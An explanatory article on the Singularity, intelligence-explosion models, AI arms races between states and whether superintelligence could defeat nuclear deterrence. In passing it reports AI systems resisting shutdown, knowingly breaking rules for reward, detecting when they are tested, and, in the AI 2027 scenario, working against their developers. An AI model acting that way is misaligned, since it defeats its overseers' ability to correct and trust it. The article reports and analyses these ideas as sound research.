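# Artificial intelligence, the Singularity and the risk of war: the transhumanist and futurist arguments and the evidence

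## What the Singularity is and why its writers expect war

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for unaided humans to follow or foresee. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop giving answers. Computer scientists, inventors and science-fiction writers developed the idea. Its most enthusiastic audience was transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind. They overlap heavily with futurists, who try to forecast technological and social change over decades but do not necessarily welcome the future they describe.

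Some of these writers expect the approach of the Singularity to bring a great war, while others expect wealth and very long lives. The expectation of war was added to the original idea in the 1980s and 1990s, largely through writing about nanotechnology.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument during the Cold War, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. He also claimed that human survival depended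 on building it early, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. But in a 1998 note, printed in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its name. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed attempt at the subject to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the full case, and in it he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His best analogy was the rise of humankind. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads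 and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such experiments faster still. He thought the breakthrough might surprise even its researchers, and that the "Post-Human era" could begin within a month or two of it, or a day or two.

Vinge thought that human extinction was one possible result. He also saw a gentler path, in which people enlarge their own intelligence through computers and networks, but he could not promise that it would be safer. He thought prohibition would fail because every advance in automation brings such a strong economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He did not trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would then favour the dangerous models. Vinge did not predict a war, but these passages shaped much of the argument that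 states will race.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date at 2045. He predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, gain access to their own designs and improve themselves in ever quicker cycles, until only enhanced people could keep up. The book's first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the Singularity as the completion of a merger between humans and machines, after which no distinction between them remains. In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps the 2045 date and expects people by then to connect their brains directly with AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

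Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would make it 1,024 times the 2000 rate by the end of the twenty-first century. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the century would bring 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress at the 2000 rate, which matches his figure of about 20,000. The calculation is sound if the doubling continues, and the dispute is over whether it will.

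These writers differ about speed because they make different assumptions about how long each doubling of machine ability takes. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, which is quick but never infinite. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the endless series would finish in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, and ability would become infinite. Physical limits would stop the series somewhere, but much of the change would still come in its last weeks. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, because engineers find the easy improvements first, growth is slower than exponential. Vinge's account resembles the case in which doublings get shorter. Kurzweil allows for growth faster than a plain exponential, but insists that the rates stay finite. Vinge also described a possible future without a Singularity, in which hardware progress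 levels off because nobody can automate the complex work of design, and no machine ever "wakes up".

The speed of the change matters a good deal to the risk of war. A jump that takes days could carry one country far ahead before its rivals noticed, while a climb over decades would give them time to copy its work, steal it or catch up. Kurzweil expects humans to become part of the superior intelligence, so a war between humans and machines makes little sense in his account, but in Vinge's worst case humans have no place in that intelligence.

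### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of these tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine was an early version of the concept. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) extends the loop beyond software to include better chips, larger-scale chip production and the investment that each success attracts. The paper accepts that the matter is open, and names the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as perhaps one of the strongest replies.

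The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, which could be a state, a world government or an AI. States might create one by treaty, or one state might impose it by gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. If a government builds powerful AI to protect its computer networks, a neighbour that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack may build more of its own. AI is prone to cause this kind of mistrust because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot count it as they count planes or missiles.

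Many writers on AI and nanotechnology use "pre-emptive" for two kinds of first strike that have different motives. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, for example because missiles across the border seem ready to launch. A false alarm can therefore trigger one. In a preventive attack, the attacker expects a rival to become stronger later, perhaps years later, and wants to stop that even though no enemy attack is on its way. Bombing a half-finished weapons plant would be preventive.

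### How war entered the argument

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, machines that would build almost any object molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Drexler wanted to show what such machines could do for medicine and wealth, but he also warned that replicating assemblers and advanced AI would let a state expand its military power very quickly. Vinge reports that Drexler thought superhuman machines were near and threatened the human status quo, and that he hoped to confine them with physical barriers or rules. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler and his collaborators, describes how commercial rivalry and secrecy might give way to military rivalry and secrecy, with nanotechnology arriving as weapons that their owners secretly plan to use first.

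In his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland developed the warning into a theory of war. The paper also contains one of the earliest uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He used it for systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

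The theory starts with two hostile states of about equal strength. Each has assemblers that can copy themselves in, say, fifteen minutes, although Gubrud expected early ones to be slower. The stock doubles with every generation, so a state that starts its build-up one generation late is outnumbered two to one, and a state that starts an hour late is outnumbered sixteen to one. Neither can safely wait to see what the other intends. As their weapons fill the oceans and near-Earth orbit, opposing forces get closer together, an attack takes less time, and the side that strikes first gains more. Gubrud concluded that two such powers could not keep a stable armed peace.

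AI makes this worse by speeding up the design of the new weapons and by removing a human limit on arms races. Gubrud argued that people limited past arms races because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general substitute for the human brain would allow a military machine that builds and runs itself, even if assemblers proved unworkable.

Yet Gubrud did not expect any state to gain a decisive lead. He thought nuclear weapons would go on deterring attack for a long time, the leaders of democracies would shrink from an unprovoked war, and rivals would be hurrying to catch up. He did expect states to fear such a lead, and he called that fear the most compelling reason to foresee an arms race. This part of the paper holds up best, because it requires only that governments believe a decisive lead is possible. The arithmetic holds up less well. Nobody has built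 a general-purpose assembler. A program can be copied to a thousand places within minutes, but the chips that run it come from factories that take years to build, so an hour's delay in an AI race does not put a country behind by sixteen to one.

Gubrud cited Vinge's Singularity. He found a technology beyond human understanding frightening, but he was more afraid of one "committed to warfare and divided against itself", because people might die in the crossfire. He proposed an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime that states would join by agreement while keeping their own local laws. This is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

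Many more people learned of the dangers from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in 1998. He worried most about technologies that copy themselves, which could do enormous harm without any armies fighting. Kurzweil (2000) answered that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In his 2005 book he added that giving up whole fields of research would drive the work underground and make it harder for responsible scientists to get the tools to defend against misuse.

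Kurzweil admits there are dangers, and in 2005 he ranked a terrorist with an engineered virus high among them. But he expects the benefits to be much greater: cures for most major diseases, cheap energy and manufactured goods for everybody. According to a summary of his 2024 book for the Next Big Idea Club, people have always had to compete for the physical needs of life, but in an age of abundance their main struggle will be for purpose and meaning. Rendall and colleagues list further reasons to hope that war can be avoided. AI might help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements, spare leaders some misjudgements and allow states to make binding promises.

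Abundance would remove scarcity as a cause of war, but other causes would remain. Gubrud had already argued that cheap local manufacture would shrink world trade, which gives nations a strong shared interest in peace, and would open the sea floor, Antarctica and space to rival claims. More goods would also do little to reassure a government that fears conquest. Kurzweil's optimism is therefore more convincing if nations fight over scarce goods than if they fight because they fear what rivals will do with their future strength.

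### Five routes to war

The writings of transhumanists, futurists and their critics contain five separate accounts of how advanced AI could lead to war.

- A race between states. Each government fears that a rival will reach superintelligence first, and the contest poisons relations until some crisis turns violent. Zoltan Istvan, the founder of the Transhumanist Party, gave the belief behind it the name "AI Imperative" in 2015: the first country to build such a machine will probably rule the world indefinitely.
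- A strike to stop a rival. A state that is losing the race attacks the leader's data centres or chip supply while it still can.
- Accidental escalation. Automated weapons and AI advice shorten the time for decisions, someone misreads a signal, and a crisis becomes a war that neither side wanted.
- A war among humans over whether to build the machines. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted one between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to prevent it, as Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told a transhumanist mailing list.
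- A war involving the machines. An AI with aims of its own fights people who try to shut it down, or rival AIs fight one another.

The race and the preventive strike are both based on the premise that being first brings dominance. If coming second meant losing only some trade and prestige, a country's leaders might still spend heavily to win, but they would have little reason to treat losing as conquest and almost none to risk nuclear retaliation by bombing the winner. As Gubrud saw, leaders who believe the premise will act on it even if it is false.

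Accidental escalation does not require anyone to believe in a winner-takes-all race. It can happen between states with equal AI, and with systems far below superintelligence. De Garis's war is fought over whether humanity should have a successor at all, and his Terrans would object just as much if every country finished its machine on the same day. A war with the machines depends on their goals and capabilities, whichever state built them. Evidence against a winner-takes-all race therefore weakens two of the five accounts and has little effect on the other three.

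As of December 2026, some of the premises are no longer speculative. AI coding agents, which carry out long software tasks with little supervision, play a crucial part in building new AI, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stages of an intelligence explosion. They also cite evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, and that the most advanced systems can often tell when researchers are testing them. Many experts expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility, and no country has yet used a lead in AI to dominate the others.

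## How a small lead in AI could become overwhelming power

The belief that being first brings dominance depends on two steps. First, AI progress has to speed up further AI progress, so that a lead of a few months widens. Second, the leader has to turn that lead into military and economic power before its rivals catch up. Writers on the intelligence explosion have worked out the first step in some mathematical detail but have given less attention to the second, where most of the practical obstacles lie.

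### Bostrom on takeoff and the gap between projects

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

In Bostrom's model, AI improves at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can hire researchers and buy computers. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to contribute more of the effort than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress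 speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

Whether the leading project completes its takeoff alone depends on whether the takeoff is shorter than its lead over rivals. Leads in past technology races have varied a good deal. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, while the first American flew in space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin.

Bostrom gave an example of a takeoff that lasts months, in which a rival is six months behind the leader. The leader takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, so it gets there three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable competing projects and form a singleton.

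*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines that advantage strictly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. Having better software for a few months would not meet this definition unless the leader used that time to make its position permanent.

### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose a leading project takes 12 months to double the capability of its AI, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the tenth about two weeks. The infinite series of doublings would finish after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. A smooth curve through these doublings gives a capability at month *t* of (1 − *t*/40)^−1.94 times the starting level. A rival follows the same path six months later.

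| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 times |
| 24 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 times |
| 36 | 88 | 15 | 6 times |
| 39 | 1,300 | 30 | 44 times |

The rival stays six months behind, but its position worsens because the leader completes about five and a half doublings between months 33 and 39, compared with less than half a doubling in its first six months.

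This result depends on each doubling taking less time than the last. If every doubling takes 12 months, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 1.4 as long as growth continues. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.2 by month 36 and 1.1 after ten years.

When capability grows at a steady rate, the leader's advantage equals 2^(*L*/*D*), where *L* is the rival's lag and *D* is the doubling time. With a six-month lag, the leader is 4 times as capable if capability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A small lead can therefore produce a very large gap even if doubling times eventually stop shortening, as long as they settle at a much shorter length than before.

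Growth would also have to stop somewhere. If AI reached a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level, the leader would get there just before month 39 and the rival would catch up just before month 45. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to do something irreversible in the roughly six months between.

The version of the example closest to the truth depends on the length of the lag, how much of the research AI can do, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, how short a round of design, training and testing can become, and where the gains run out. The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which has rarely been true of important technologies.

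### The dispute over self-improvement

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms and runs them on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion it expands chip production too. The type affects the balance of power because a software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, perhaps before outsiders noticed. A full-stack explosion would need factories, power stations and supply chains in many places, so more companies and countries would share in the gains.

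In many models, whether the software loop takes off depends on a number called *r*, which measures how steeply the returns to algorithm research diminish. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says *r* is commonly estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slowly. If *r* is above 1, the feedback outweighs the diminishing returns, and in Davidson's illustrative chart software improves sharply within five to eight months of AI taking over the research.

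The estimate may be too high. Some algorithms bring large benefits only in very large training runs, and companies have been enlarging their runs every year. During a software explosion the supply of chips would hardly grow, so the same discoveries would bring smaller gains. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company compares its 2026 algorithms with those of 2025. It finds a gain of about threefold by the natural method, but 2.5-fold if it holds computing power at the 2025 level. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

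*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the usual models treat self-improvement as continuous when AI research happens in rounds. In these models, capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to some power. Growth is exponential if the power is 1, but if the power is even slightly higher, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. In rounds, any finite number of finite improvements, however large, has a finite total, so reaching infinity by a fixed date would require completing infinitely many rounds before then. The length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the rounds' total length to be finite.

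The 40-month example meets that condition, which is a reason to distrust its last weeks. If each round brings one doubling, the twentieth round lasts only about ten hours. If the rounds shrank more slowly, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first round's length and so on, their total time would have no limit and they would never reach infinity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly unless something else about the system improves. He considers it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a faster exponential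 rate once the time between generations cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

Much of the danger remains even if progress never becomes infinite. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year. A six-month lag would then equal five years of ordinary research. He also counts the widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the risks of self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

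David Thorstad, who is more sceptical, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is a strong one and needs strong evidence, which its defenders, including Bostrom, have not supplied. Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth can also run into physical limits, and the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI made nine-tenths of research instantaneous and left the last tenth unchanged, research would go only ten times faster.

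Thorstad's final objection is that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, in computer chess, for example. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens that example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both sides of the debate have trouble measuring gains in intelligence, because it has no agreed unit. An AI with 44 times its rival's effective computing power would not necessarily produce war plans 44 times as good.

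The case against endless acceleration is therefore strong, but progress at ten times the human pace would be enough to alarm a government that fears falling behind. Thorstad's points about ideas and bottlenecks do not rule out that pace. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down.

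Researchers have been divided for years over whether AI would greatly speed up technological progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked how likely it was that, once AI did nearly all research, progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was in the 41 to 60 per cent range, as in earlier surveys since 2016. The respondents answered in 2023, before AI agents did much of the programming in AI laboratories.

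### Signs of acceleration in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) its record of pretraining loss, which companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

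*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

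A feedback loop would produce this acceleration, but other things could too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed its problems around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models much better. Ord has suggested that the way the curve was measured could account for its shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

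Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Tests of finished models give mixed evidence that progress is speeding up. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half for models released in 2024 and 2025. If task length is the right measure, the faster rate increases the advantage of a six-month lead from 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning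 models, which work through a problem before they answer. One of its four measures showed no speed-up, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, challenges the expectation that leads compound. On Epoch AI's combined index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which carried it ahead of the other companies. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up and took the lead. Each company sped up once, at a different time, which looks more like a new training method reaching one laboratory after another than a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress.

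AI nevertheless does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Code is an input to research, so eight times as much code does not mean research goes eight times faster. On this evidence, AI progress has sped up and AI has contributed to it, but nobody has shown that each gain makes the next one come sooner.

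### AI 2027 as a dated scenario

The most widely read attempt to put dates on the argument is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government nationalises AI research and begins to gather the country's best researchers and chips into one project. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, AI overtakes the best human programmers the next month, and by September AI is making algorithmic progress fifty times faster than people would alone.

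At that pace, OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent equals a hundred months of ordinary research, or more than eight years. OpenBrain's managers then learn that their newest AI may be working against them. In one ending they keep racing and the AI eventually kills humanity, and in the other they slow down. When the scenario was published, its authors said that 2027 was the single most likely year for the change, but that their median estimates were later.

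By December 2026 the scenario's predictions about technology had proved more accurate than those about politics. AI agents were writing much of the code for new AI, and progress had accelerated. But neither country had concentrated its effort on one developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading firms in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. This makes the scenario's contest between two projects less realistic, since a government trying to preserve a lead would have many competitors to watch. The argument depends on what happens from February to September 2027, which is still to come.

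### Turning capability into power

Patell and Guest say a state with much better AI than anyone else's might, among other things, design new "wonder weapons", carry out devastating cyberattacks and run expertly designed influence campaigns. Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence would be good at is similar but also includes strategic planning and making money.

These uses take very different amounts of time. A new weapon needs materials, machine tools, factories, tests and trained crews. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent about 90% of its budget on plants and fissile material, and much less on designing the weapons. A superintelligent designer might have found a better bomb much faster, but people would still have had to build the plants and separate the uranium.

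The formula for a steady lead also applies to factories. If the leader's stock of new weapons doubles every year and its rival starts making the same weapons six months later, the leader has 1.4 times as many, however much better its software was when it designed them. A leader in AI could win a war of production only if its AI also made factories multiply much faster, as in a full-stack explosion, or if its designs were so good that a small number of weapons decided the war.

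The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues discuss stress the time needed for procurement, production and putting new ideas into practice. Electric motors did not supply most of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to gain much from electricity. Competent AI managers could shorten such delays, but construction would still be necessary, and governments might refuse to let an AI reorganise a power grid or an army because they could not risk a failure.

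The leader may also be a company with no army. Patell and Guest note that the US government can buy what it needs, and in 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. But officials still have to notice that a model matters, test it and decide what to trust it with, which could take up much of a six-month lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

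Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception. They need no new factories, and the leader could launch them within hours of training a capable model. By deleting a rival's AI research or disabling its data centres, the leader could extend a six-month lead to years. That is the quickest way to turn a temporary lead into the lasting kind Bostrom had in mind. But the attack would have to work nearly everywhere at once, against a country that could disconnect its computers, restore them from backups and, if it had nuclear weapons, retaliate.

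### Theft, copying and the present gap

A rival can catch up by stealing the leader's trained model. The model is a set of numbers in a computer file, so a spy who copies the file acquires years of work. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In the worked example, a theft at month 36 would eliminate the leader's sixfold advantage.

How long a thief could keep level with the leader depends on how many chips it has and how fast the leader's AI improves. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the model, so its research would probably go more slowly. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every month, a model stolen two months ago is only a quarter as capable as the newest one. Theft is therefore an effective way to keep up in a slow takeoff, but much less effective in a very fast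 one unless the thief can keep stealing newer models.

Rivals can also copy without breaking in, by reading published papers, hiring people who know the methods, and training their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Following is easier than leading because the follower already knows which approaches work. The United States has tried to limit this copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation are putting pressure on Chinese laboratories, and that their models may fall as much as nine months behind.

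Other estimates are lower. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found a four-month lag for Chinese models that anyone can download and run. If task length kept doubling every three and a half months, a lead of four to nine months would let the leader's AI complete tasks about two to six times as long. That would be a useful commercial advantage, and perhaps a military one in some kinds of hacking, but it is far smaller than the gap in the example's final weeks.

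Estimates in percentages are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These figures compare test scores and cannot be converted into months. Many tests also have a maximum score, so the gap narrows as both sides approach it, even if the leader is still pulling ahead on harder problems.

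Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, its newest release at the time. The best American laboratories may therefore be further ahead of China than published estimates suggest, unless Chinese laboratories are also holding back models.

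## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with a large lead in AI would still have to fear any rival that could destroy its cities. Even a rival years behind could refuse any demand it thought intolerable if it had a few dozen nuclear missiles that nobody could find. Building superintelligence first would therefore bring dominance over a nuclear power only if superintelligence could remove the threat of retaliation. Some writers on AI think it could. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt it, although they are less confident if the takeoff is very fast.

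### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When two countries both have it, neither can gain by striking first, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. A country with 200 warheads on hidden submarines is harder to disarm than one with 2,000 at known airfields.

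Nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads them among underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large trucks. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy named three ways to defeat a nuclear force. An attacker could destroy every weapon before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

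### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. He made the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, and thinks a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

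His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi missile. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers throughout the war, but a US Air Force survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had hit even one, because trucks and decoys looked much like launchers from the air.

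Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more cautious. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most ways but is still deterred by their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer is. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power and water supplies might bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would need something like a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could not hide, a way to pinpoint all mobile launchers, or a missile defence that eliminated the enemy's ability to strike back. They do not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

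Submarines are the hardest target. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites, and others that use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy had a smaller success during parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, when it tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

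Finding mobile launchers looks like a better use of AI, since intelligence agencies already collect more images than their analysts can examine. An attacker that doesn't know a launcher's exact position can bombard the whole area where it might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed for each launcher.

Missile defence has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not a force as large as Russia's. A much better system would change the strategic position by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first even if it couldn't destroy all of its enemy's weapons.

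An attack on command networks would probably only delay retaliation. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the captain would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. Russia's Perimetr system would pass launch authority to field commanders, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). Hackers who delayed a launch order by an hour would still need to find and destroy the weapons within that hour.

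### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest answer to these claims in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He first objects that if writers may credit the machine with any power that physics allows, they can imagine a new attack to defeat every proposed defence, and nobody can draw conclusions about policy. He compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do.

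Physics and randomness both limit what a superintelligence could do. No machine will send a missile faster than light. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the plan until the order goes out, however intelligent it is. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way. Fearon also expects complexity to prevent exact prediction. Whether a war will break out in a given year depends on countless small events that nobody observes, and these interact in more ways the further ahead one forecasts.

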